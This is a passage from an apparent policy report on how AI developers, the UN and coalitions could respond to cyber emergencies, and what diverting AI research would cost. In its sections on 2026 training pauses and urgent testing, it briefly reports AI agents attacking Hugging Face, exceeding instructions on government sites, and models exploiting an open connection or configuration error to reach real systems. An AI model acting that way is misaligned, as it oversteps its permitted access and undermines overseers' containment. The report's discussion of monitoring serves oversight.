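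A rival that saw American AI developers suddenly repairing those networks might conclude that the US expected a war, or was preparing to start one and wanted to survive the retaliation. The work itself could also look like an attack. If the engineers searched for flaws in equipment that the rival also used, the rival would have reason to worry about its own equipment.

These are inferences from how the systems work, so it is hard to say how likely such a misunderstanding is. But a cautious developer could limit its emergency work to clearly civilian systems, such as hospitals and water utilities, and leave systems that carry attack warnings or launch orders to the military's own specialists. Its government could tell the rival what the work was for. Repairs would also cause less alarm in calmer times than during a standoff.

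A developer might also be asked to help commanders interpret warnings or choose a response. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also points out that few concrete scenarios yet describe how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Developers could help write and test such scenarios in peacetime, which would probably be safer than supplying an untested AI system during a crisis.

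### What the US and China have agreed about human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). This was the two countries' first such statement, and it created no way to check compliance. Official nuclear talks between them had already stalled, and it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

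The understanding of November 2026 appears to cover more but rests on weaker evidence. The day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so the public has only Bessent's account of it.

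In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the agreement as meaning that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". This wording doesn't specify how much control the human must have. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's plan would be involved but hardly in control. The 2024 statement is stronger on this point because it refers to human control of the decision itself. As reported, neither would stop a government from using AI to analyse a warning or recommend a response.

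Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This repeats a principle the US and the Soviet Union first agreed on in 1985, and it doesn't settle what an AI system may do. Since neither US-China understanding binds companies, an AI developer would have to set its own limits in its contracts with the military. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 suggests that a government may resist such limits.

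### After a detonation

No country has experienced a nuclear attack since 1945, so there is no modern case to learn from. The IAEA's network can respond to a radiation emergency whatever its cause, including a terrorist's bomb. But its teams do not work in places they consider unsafe, so they might have to stay away during a war.

Damage mapping is the best established of the possible uses of AI. A model compares satellite images from before and after a disaster and marks buildings that seem to have collapsed. Rescue teams used such maps after the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023. A nuclear explosion would be harder to map, because smoke could hide the ground and a model trained on earthquakes might misclassify burned buildings. Satellite images also don't show radiation, so rescuers would need measurements from the ground or aircraft to know which streets they could enter.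 The IAEA added mapping of such measurements to its network in 2018.

A model could help with logistics by turning thousands of messages into a list of who needed water, fuel or burn treatment, then suggesting which lorry or hospital should take each request. Good suggestions would depend on accurate information about blocked roads and empty beds. Translation would help foreign teams read local instructions, but someone should check every number and unit, because changing millisieverts to microsieverts would make a dangerous dose look a thousand times smaller.

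Public information would be most valuable in the first hours. A common rule of thumb is that radiation from fallout drops to a tenth of its level for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. If the dose rate is 1,000 millisieverts an hour one hour after the explosion, it would be about 100 after seven hours and about 10 after two days. People can therefore avoid much of the danger by getting inside a solid building quickly and staying there. An AI model could explain this in many languages, but people would need to hear it before they go out to look for their families.

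The model is most likely to be unavailable after a nuclear explosion. The blast could destroy data centres, power lines and telephone masts, and an explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electrical equipment over a very wide area. In 1962, an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Even if the developer's data centre was safe in another country, survivors and rescuers might have no connection to it.

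When the IAEA's field teams go to a place without working infrastructure, they are supposed to bring generators, communications equipment, and enough food and water for 72 hours. An AI developer could similarly prepare a portable computer that holds a smaller model, maps, and medical guidance. The model would be less capable than the company's best one but would work without the internet. Printed instructions would still be necessary.

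An AI developer's electricity might be more useful than its computing. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much power as 80,000 American homes. If the data centre shared a damaged grid with hospitals and water pumps, the developer could help most by shutting down its training runs, provided that the grid operator could deliver the freed power where it was needed.

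## What the UN and other international bodies can do

No international official can redirect an AI developer's chips or engineers in an emergency the way a national grid operator can redirect electricity. The United Nations has no direct authority over companies and owns very little of what responders to a cyber emergency would need. What it can contribute depends on how much authority a task requires.

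| Task | UN body best placed to do it | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing governments and companies together | The Secretary-General | An invitation | Anyone can decline |
| Sharing information | The disarmament office and the scientific panel on AI | Governments and companies willing to report | No right to inspect a developer |
| Matching requests with offers of help | The humanitarian office, OCHA | A request, and a list of offers | No list of AI resources |
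| Giving legitimacy | The General Assembly | A majority vote | Its resolutions are recommendations |
| Issuing binding decisions | The Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Binds states, which must then bind companies |

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, already matches requests for help with offers after earthquakes and floods, and aims to get an assessment team to the scene within 12 to 48 hours. It needs the affected country's consent to do this, but not a vote. Under a 2015 agreement, satellite companies also provide capacity and equipment to the UN-led group that restores communications after disasters. No UN office appears to keep a list of AI models, chips or specialists for emergencies.

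The General Assembly can make an emergency effort look less like the project of one country, because all 193 members have a vote there. In September 2014 it approved a UN mission against Ebola in West Africa two days after the Secretary-General proposed it. But the UN had started very late, after more than 2,000 people had died.

The Security Council is the only UN body that could order governments to help in such an emergency. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that the Council has done little to work out what this means for AI. The Council also lacks regular access to technical experts and has trouble establishing who is responsible for an attack. But it called the Ebola epidemic a threat to international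 peace and security, so it could probably say the same of a cyber emergency before anyone knew who had caused it.

Such a finding would not get Kenya any chips. The Council would have to order the US government to compel the developer in California, and the US could veto the order, as could China, Russia, Britain or France. Even a resolution that asks little can take months. On 23 March 2020, the Secretary-General called for a ceasefire in all wars so that countries could fight COVID-19. The Council took 100 days to support the call, largely because the US and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization.

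### The Emergency Platform

In March 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an Emergency Platform after a "complex global shock", meaning a crisis that harms many countries and several parts of society at once. His examples included pandemics, a major accident in space and large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace. The platform would be a set of procedures for bringing people together faster, which he could start when needed without creating a permanent organisation.

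The Secretary-General would decide when a shock was serious enough to start the platform, after consulting the affected countries, the President of the General Assembly and others. He did not propose a numerical threshold. Participants could include governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and outside experts. Each would have to promise something that directly helped the response and would be accountable for delivering it. The platform would run for a limited period, which the Secretary-General could extend.

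In the invented case, Guterres's proposal would have let him call Canada, Kenya, Poland, the US, the two developers and their cloud companies to a meeting on Tuesday. No company would have had to attend, but a developer that did would have had to say how much compute or how many engineers it would contribute. This is probably the closest any UN proposal has come to arranging a diversion of AI development, although Guterres did not design it for that purpose.

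Many governments disliked the automatic trigger. Some developing countries worried that a Secretary-General could declare a crisis on their territory and let outsiders interfere in it. Others thought the decision belonged to member states, or that the platform would duplicate the work of agencies such as the World Health Organization. Guterres had offered assurances that the platform would respect national sovereignty and leave existing agencies' responsibilities alone. Still, the objection to the trigger is hard to dismiss, because a vague definition of a global shock gives a lot of discretion to whoever applies it. But requiring a vote first would remove most of the speed that made the idea worthwhile.

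The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, keeps the idea of a complex global shock but doesn't mention an Emergency Platform. It supports the Secretary-General's role in convening governments and coordinating the UN system during such a shock, and asks him to consider ways to strengthen the response "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". He can therefore still invite the developers to a meeting, but governments have not agreed in advance that he may start an emergency process or that attendees must make any commitments.

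### The cyber contact list and the permanent forum

The UN has made more progress on the smaller task of helping governments reach each other in a serious cyber incident. A working group on cybersecurity, open to all member states from 2021 to 2025, set up a directory in which each participating government lists a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to contact. The UN's disarmament office runs the directory, which opened in May 2024, and regularly sends test messages to check that somebody answers. More than 100 countries had joined by early 2025.

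The directory would help a Polish official find a counterpart in Nairobi if both governments had joined and kept their entries current. It would not have helped OpenAI find the right person in Australia after the Medicare breach, because only governments can use it. It also doesn't oblige anyone to send help. The closest thing to such a duty is one of the 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace that the General Assembly endorsed in 2015. Under that norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for assistance from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. The norm applies to governments, so the US could follow it by sending a few of its own specialists, without asking an AI developer to do anything.

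The working group's successor is a permanent forum usually called the Global Mechanism. It holds a plenary meeting every year and is reviewed every five years. It also has two groups for more detailed work, one of which focuses on helping countries build their cyber skills. The forum makes decisions by consensus, so any government can block one. Governments can also object to particular companies and other outside organisations taking part. Russia and Ukraine both used objections to keep organisations out of the earlier working group.

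The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in July 2026. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026) records a side event on how to share the benefits of AI in cyber defence fairly. An organiser from the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, said there that restricted access to the most advanced models was becoming normal. The Forum had just launched a network of AI and cybersecurity experts to gather better evidence on fair sharing. That evidence may help Kenya argue for access in a few years' time, but the Mechanism's plenary meets once a year, which is too seldom to manage an attack that spreads in a day.

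### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council debated AI in 2023 and 2024, as Arab News reports, and again in 2025, when speakers called it a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The Council's September 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France thought the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge that people can use for peaceful or harmful ends, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

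The four invited speakers agreed most closely about reporting incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast and accurate reporting, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new weaknesses.
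- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. He also proposed common safety tests and narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted developers to have to share the full record of what an AI agent did. His own staff had to reconstruct the July attack from their logs, so he had good reason to ask.

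Altman's channels would be the most useful of these in an emergency, because they would include the people who run the pumps. None of the four proposals, as Xinhua reports them, would commit a developer to lend chips or staff to another country. Bengio trusted the companies much less than the two chief executives did. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council the companies could slow down if they chose to, and that he called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

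The United States and China disagreed about what the UN should do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He thought the Council and similar bodies should share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

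China gives up little by taking a position that sounds more helpful to Kenya. It can veto any Council decision, and Fu's appeal for open-source AI also favours the many Chinese developers that publish their models. He is not known to have offered any country Chinese compute or engineers. The American refusal matters more in practice, because most of the chips are in the US.

Britain and France took positions between the two. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people. He wanted more rigorous model testing, more openness from developers and stronger defences for critical infrastructure, on the assumption that somebody would misuse AI even if every model passed its tests. Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign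 Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For France, Barrot wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and insisted that talks be between governments, according to a Chinese-language account by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Talks on those terms could leave out the companies that own the models.

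### What the UN did next

The meeting was a briefing, and the Council does not appear to have adopted anything on AI emergencies in the two months that followed. It discussed technology again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres used the debate to ask for common ways to evaluate risks and for independent oversight that would also cover the companies.

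A day earlier, Guterres was in Barbados, where the UN and the Barbadian government held a summit on AI safety. He urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* notes that he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue this.

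The participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. The proposal is meant for development and doesn't cover emergencies. But if East Africa had such a pool, Kenya could switch it to checking hospital software without asking anyone in Washington. Kenya would still need a good model it could download.

A vote in late November showed how divided the General Assembly is. One of its committees approved a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions and says that the US and the EU objected. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* gives 42 abstentions and says that Russia wrote the draft and that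 Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The whole Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

Some governments may have opposed the text because of who sponsored it, since EU governments had supported a UN role in AI before. Still, fewer than half of the UN's members voted for a text that required very little of them. A resolution calling for countries to share chips in an emergency would presumably be harder to pass.

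### Smaller groups that could act sooner

Several smaller bodies have money, staff or habits of cooperation that the UN lacks for this kind of emergency. The table shows whether each of the three countries in the invented case could turn to them.

| Body | Likely help | Canada | Kenya | Poland | Others left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU cyber reserve | Private response teams | Only with a special agreement | No | Yes | Most countries outside Europe |
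| NATO | Allied cyber specialists | Yes | No | Yes | China, India, all of Africa |
| G7 | Quick agreement among leaders | Yes | No | Through the EU | China, India, Russia |
| Financial Stability Board | Coordination between financial authorities | Yes | Through a regional group | Through the EU and a regional group | Most developing countries |
| Network of AI security institutes | Advice on models | Yes | Yes | Through the EU | China, Russia, most of Africa |

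The EU's cyber reserve is the most developed of these. Under a 2025 law, the Cyber Solidarity Act, the EU signs contracts with trusted security firms before an emergency. When a serious incident exceeds what a member country can handle, that country's cyber agency asks for help and should get an answer within 48 hours. If several countries ask at once, officials weigh the severity of each incident, the importance of the damaged services and the risk that the incident will spread to other countries. If nobody needs the firms, the EU can use the hours it has paid for on tests and training.

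Countries outside the EU can use the reserve if they have joined the EU's digital funding programme and their agreement covers it. This mainly benefits neighbours such as Ukraine and Moldova. ENISA received only €36 million to run the reserve for three years, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI committed to cyberdefence in September. The reserve pays for incident response, so it could send people to a Polish water utility but has no AI compute to provide. An AI developer might take part through one of the contracted firms.

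The EU also has a plan for who talks to whom in a cyber crisis, which its governments updated in June 2025. National response teams exchange technical details, a network of senior cyber officials compares the effects in each country, and ministers and ambassadors make the political decisions. The plan is only a recommendation, but it gives Poland a procedure that officials have practised, whereas Canada and Kenya would first have to find out whom to ask.

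Since 2014, NATO has treated a serious cyberattack as a possible reason for collective defence, though all its members would have to agree. Albania considered asking for this in 2022, after an attack it blamed on Iran, but decided against it. Under a scheme NATO launched in 2023, a member can instead ask the others for cyber specialists. NATO could probably send useful help to Poland within days. But it is a military alliance, so having its engineers in a power company could alarm a rival even more than having a developer's engineers there. That would be a reason to use a civilian body if one could act as quickly.

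The G7 has no permanent staff and no power to give orders, but its small group of leaders can talk at short notice, as they did by video on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They include the US president, who could approve an export licence or a priority order that foreign victims were waiting for. The G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, includes China and the African Union, so it would represent more of the victims, but it would probably take longer to agree.

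If the attack spread from hospitals to banks, the Financial Stability Board would be useful because its members include both the US and China. In 2025 it published a common format for banks to report cyber incidents and other operational failures. Chatham House suggests extending the board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI, but the board couldn't do much for a water utility.

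The network of AI security institutes, to which Kenya already belongs, may be the best source of technical help with AI itself. The response teams that Chatham House proposes would diagnose a threat and help contain it, as medical teams do when the World Health Organization sends them to an outbreak. Some institutes have agreements with the leading developers, so they could also tell Kenya whom to contact at each company. But the institutes are mainly research bodies, and most have no mandate for emergency work and few people to spare for it, so governments would have to provide the mandate and the staff.

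### Whether to rely on the UN or on a coalition

The usual argument for putting the UN in charge is that an attack can spread to any country that runs the affected software, and all of those countries have a seat at the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that no country can contain such risks with its own rules and that competing arrangements make cooperation harder, and it proposes a system centred on the UN. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and its proposal matches the Chinese government's stated preference, though its contributors include researchers from Britain, Germany and elsewhere.

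The main argument for coalitions is speed. Chatham House thinks that talks among all countries will probably be too slow for an emergency response to an AI crisis, although they can produce shared language and agreed limits beforehand. Allies already exchange intelligence, and a developer may be more willing to reveal a flaw to five governments it knows than to all 193 UN members. Coalitions can also include the countries that have the chips, whereas a UN resolution that the US opposed would have no effect on a developer in California.

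Supporters of the UN can reply that it is slow mainly when governments have to negotiate a text. OCHA sends people to earthquakes without waiting for the Security Council, and an office with a similar mandate could pass Kenya's request to a developer the same afternoon. This addresses the delay, but the office could still struggle to find a willing developer. Dozens of countries can send a field hospital after an earthquake, so OCHA can usually find a willing one. Only a few companies in two countries have the most capable AI models, and if they all refuse, the UN has nobody else to ask.

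The weakness of coalitions is that they tend to look after their own members. Supporters can reply that coalitions are free to help outsiders, and that a small, effective group is more useful to Kenya than a large, ineffective one. The record of helping outsiders is mixed, since the Federal Reserve extended swap lines to Brazil and Mexico but not to India or Indonesia. A coalition could, however, commit in writing beforehand to reserve a set amount of help for outsiders. Its members would have reason to keep that promise, because malicious software in Kenyan hospitals can spread to their own.

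A coalition that included the US would probably exclude China, and vice versa. Each coalition could then hold information that victims in the other needed. The planned US-China incident channel might carry some of that information, but no third country has a right to see what passes through it. The UN could circulate a warning to everyone if the US or China was willing to share it.

Countries could split the work between a coalition and the UN. The coalition could make the decisions that depend on trust and scarce equipment, such as which engineers to send and who may use an unrestricted model. A small office loosely connected to the UN could take requests from countries outside the coalition, check that they were genuine and publish the outcomes when it was safe. The International Y2K Cooperation Center worked well with a similar connection, which suggests that such an office would not need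 a treaty. The US government might tolerate the office because it would have no power over American companies. The office could not force a developer to grant a request from Kenya, but it would make the request less likely to go unnoticed, as OpenAI's email to Australia did for a day and a half.

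## What diversion costs continuing research

If an AI developer granted Kenya's request, it would have to take engineers and chips off other work. Displacement is the loss of other research when people, money or equipment move to an emergency. Nobody has measured it for AI, because no developer is known to have gone through a full diversion. The best measurements come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when much of medicine turned to a single disease. AI developers also interrupted their own research several times in 2026, and those interruptions give some idea of how quickly research can stop and restart.

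### Medical research during the pandemic

In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) studied about 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. They sorted the papers into about 28,000 topics and calculated the share of each topic's 2020 papers that also dealt with COVID-19. The share was 96% for loss of taste, a symptom of the disease. They then compared each topic's monthly output before and after January 2020.

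Research output on the topics closest to COVID-19 grew by a factor of about 6.5, while output on unrelated topics fell by 10 to 12%. The fall was 16 to 19% in a count that gave more weight to papers in highly cited journals, so COVID-19 work probably took up much of the space in those journals. Publications from clinical trials on unrelated topics fell by 24%.

The growth is better evidence of diversion than the fall. To measure the growth, Riccaboni and Verginer compared COVID-19 topics with unrelated ones over the same months, which cancels out anything that affected all of them equally. The fall was measured by comparing 2020 with 2019, so it may partly reflect lockdowns, which closed laboratories and schools. In *Collateral damage*, Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023) expected medical research to suffer more than other sciences, but found that publication rates dropped abruptly in every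 area they checked. Non-medical fields presumably lost few people to COVID-19 research, so something else must explain most of their decline.

The figure of 10 to 12% probably overstates how much research was lost to diversion in 2020, because many papers published that year reported work from earlier years, and some journals rushed COVID-19 papers through while other papers waited. Some of the loss, though, would have shown up only later.

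### How British trials stopped and restarted

Clinical trials provide more direct evidence, because the British government openly ordered the diversion. On 16 March 2020 it suspended nearly all health service research unrelated to COVID-19. Hospitals could continue a study if stopping it would seriously harm its patients, as with some experimental cancer treatments.

Wyatt, Faulkner-Gurstein and colleagues followed one London hospital trust in *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* (2021), using interviews, a staff questionnaire and about 40 hours of meetings. The trust had 860 non-commercial studies open in January 2020 and 13 open on 14 April. By then it had moved 131 of its 165 clinical research staff (79%) to other duties, mostly patient care.

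Restarting took much longer than stopping. The trust had 201 studies open in August, 586 in October and 642 the following January. Part of the remaining gap was normal because some studies had finished recruiting patients. Only 62 studies were still on hold because of COVID-19. A central committee had helped the trust choose COVID-19 studies quickly, but it also had to approve each restart, and one research manager complained of studies being "number 507 in the queue".

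The national figures are similar. In England, hospitals paused 70% of 3,906 non-commercial studies at the peak, and only 12% remained open to new patients, according to *Managing clinical trials during COVID-19*. About a month into the restart, 55% were still on hold (Research Professional News, *Despite ‘good progress’ in restarting research, challenges remain*). By the following January, 31% of paused studies had not restarted, a figure that also includes commercial studies (Research Professional News, *Health funder says it is ‘actively collaborating’*). The government's programme to clear the backlog began only in March 2022, according to *OptiBreech collaborative care versus standard care for women with a breech-presenting fetus*, which reports on a trial the programme affected.

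Some studies had to stop twice. *Very early invasive angiography versus standard of care* describes a heart trial that stopped in March 2020, restarted at a few hospitals in late July and stopped again in December.

During the pandemic, recruitment fell even in clinical trials that never halted. *Clinical Trials* (2021), by the charity Cancer Research UK, reports that 40 of the 88 trials recruiting patients in March 2020 halted because of the pandemic, for a median of 105 days. By September 2021, recruitment was at about 70% of its earlier level in these trials and about 66% in the trials that never halted. Trial teams most often blamed limited hospital resources, which could slow a trial whether or not it had halted.

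Some of the damage was temporary. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Non-COVID-19 Clinical Trials* found that trials stopped more often than in normal years but completed at a similar rate, and that the number of new trials recovered later in 2020. Trials close to finishing were the least likely to be stopped. An AI developer might likewise finish a nearly complete model and postpone research that had just begun.

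An AI developer could restart research faster than a hospital because it doesn't have to recruit patients, and it would be unlikely to face a lockdown. But its research would compete with the emergency response for the same chips, a problem medical researchers rarely had.

### The pauses and staff moves of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says other research and work on customer products continued.

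The delay was longer than two weeks. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and so were many projects involving Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities. The large run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how many weeks it had lost.

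A second pause followed in September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In October, OpenAI instead attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

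In early April, Anthropic's security team began work across the company to strengthen its defences, and this effort took priority over research where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that about 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

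Anthropic made this reassignment before the summer's incidents, because its models were becoming attractive to attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing faster than its defences. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

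Anthropic's move is the best available evidence that a developer can reassign more than a hundred engineers for months, and OpenAI's pauses show that major training can stop for a couple of weeks and then resume. Both are only partial evidence about a wider emergency. The companies were fixing their own problems, so the work also protected their future research, and the engineers already knew the systems. Neither company had to send a team to repair infrastructure abroad or negotiate with several governments.

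### A simple estimate of the delay

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

**delay = share of research compute diverted × weeks + restart time**

Suppose a developer diverts 40% of its research compute for 10 weeks and then needs 2 weeks to restart. It loses 4 weeks of research during the emergency (0.4 × 10) and another 2 while engineers reload saved work, check the machines and return to their projects, for a total delay of 6 weeks.

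This assumes that research slows in proportion to the compute it loses, that the researchers stay at work, that the restart costs two full weeks of progress, and that the emergency teaches the developer nothing useful. The table changes these assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 40% × 10 + 2 | 6 weeks |
| Dropping the least useful experiments cuts progress by only 20% | 20% × 10 + 2 | 4 weeks |
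| All progress depends on one training run that needs every chip | 100% × 10 + 2 | 12 weeks |
| Specialist staff are the limit, and 70% of them leave | 70% × 10 + 2 | 9 weeks |
| The diversion comes in two parts, with two restarts | 40% × 10 + 2 + 2 | 8 weeks |
| The emergency work saves three weeks of planned work | 40% × 10 + 2 − 3 | 3 weeks |

Staff can easily be the main constraint on research. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do with each environment that automatic tools flagged. More chips would not have removed that bottleneck, and losing some chips might have caused little delay, but losing the reviewers would have delayed all the work that depended on them.

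The emergency work may also teach the developer something. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, and the exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The pause improved OpenAI's security and helped other Brotli users. Repairing a water utility would probably teach a developer less about its own systems, though it could learn how its model handles unfamiliar equipment. When estimating lost research time, the developer should subtract only the time saved on work it already planned to do.

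Some losses continue after research restarts. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. If a diversion revealed a need for similar monitoring elsewhere, the formula would not count the extra computing.

### When safety research loses its specialists

An emergency response would need people who know how models find flaws, how they misbehave and how to contain them. Developers need many of the same people for safety research, which tries to make models behave as intended and tests whether they are dangerous. If those people left for ten weeks while training continued, a developer could finish a more capable model without knowing how safe it was.

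One reply is that emergency response and safety research overlap less than they seem to. A researcher who studies why a model deceives its users would have little to offer a hospital that needed to rebuild its servers. Safety researchers who do response work also learn how models behave outside a laboratory. And if training slows, there are fewer new models to test.

The last point depends on what the developer diverts. A company under commercial pressure might prefer to lend its safety staff and keep its training chips, since that would delay its next product less in the short run. It could avoid the worst result by adopting a rule that training must slow at least as much as pre-release safety work does.

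### When a helper falls behind its rivals

A six-week delay matters more if competitors don't share it. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's explanation raised the problem of one developer pausing alone. By August, OpenAI had paused, while Anthropic said its safeguards meant it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the companies might release models at different times as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's later account showed that it had also paused some training.

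Governments have the same worry about rival countries. After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" and intended to stay ahead. A president who thinks this way might hesitate to let American developers spend weeks on Polish and Kenyan hospitals while Chinese developers keep training.

Yet a large lead also makes it easier for a country to help without falling behind. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival would still be about 11 weeks ahead after losing six weeks. OpenAI's first pause did not stop it from preparing Astra for release, and two weeks after describing the pause, the company said the model would be available soon. A developer may also win customers by helping, because hospitals and governments will remember who helped them.

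This reply is weaker for a developer whose rivals are only weeks behind, and weaker still if emergencies keep happening and the same company helps each time. OpenAI said after its second pause that it expected to have to pause again, so a developer should plan for repeated interruptions even without outside emergencies.

### When urgent use skips testing

Safety tests matter even when a pump station is out of control and a week seems too long to wait, because responders would probably want a model with fewer safeguards. The incidents Anthropic disclosed involved such models. Anthropic had removed their cyber safeguards for testing, and the models reached real computers because someone had left an internet connection open. Responders would be connecting a similar model to real systems on purpose, including some that the attackers had already damaged.

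The pandemic shows that approval can become faster without weaker rules. At the London trust, the median time to approve a study fell from 187 days in the financial year 2019/20 to 62 days in 2020/21. Wyatt and colleagues found that most formal requirements stayed the same. Approvals were faster because staff had far fewer studies to review and dealt with COVID-19 studies first. A developer could likewise speed up testing of a model that responders wanted by moving testers from the model planned for next year.

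But some checks weakened. The trust at first stopped its usual consultation with patients about research, and some researchers worried about publishing results before other scientists had reviewed them. The equivalent in an AI emergency would be dropping checks that seemed slow, because their benefits were hard to see.

Anthropic's advice to outside testers suggests three precautions that responders could keep: stating exactly which systems the model may touch, checking its network connections before each test, and using monitoring that can stop it. Anthropic prefers that testers give the model no internet access, but that would often be impossible in a live response, so monitoring would matter more. These steps would not make an unfamiliar model safe, but skipping them to save a few hours would be hard to justify.

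### When emergency money speeds up AI development

Governments might pay for new chips, data centres and power connections so that developers could help without stopping their research. After the emergency, the developers could use this equipment to train stronger models, much as universities and companies kept advantages they had gained from wartime research.

A diversion could speed up AI development even if the government thinks it has slowed it, because the developer could gain more from extra compute than it loses to the delay. For example, a developer might lose six weeks but end up with 15% more research compute for the following year. If progress again rises in proportion to compute, the developer gains 0.15 × 52 = 7.8 weeks and finishes the year almost two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

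Emergency work does not always depend on new money. Riccaboni and Verginer found that among the topics closest to COVID-19, the number of papers listing a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled. Those grants predated the pandemic, so researchers must have redirected existing money. This was quick and did not require a permanent expansion, but it took money away from the grants' original purposes.

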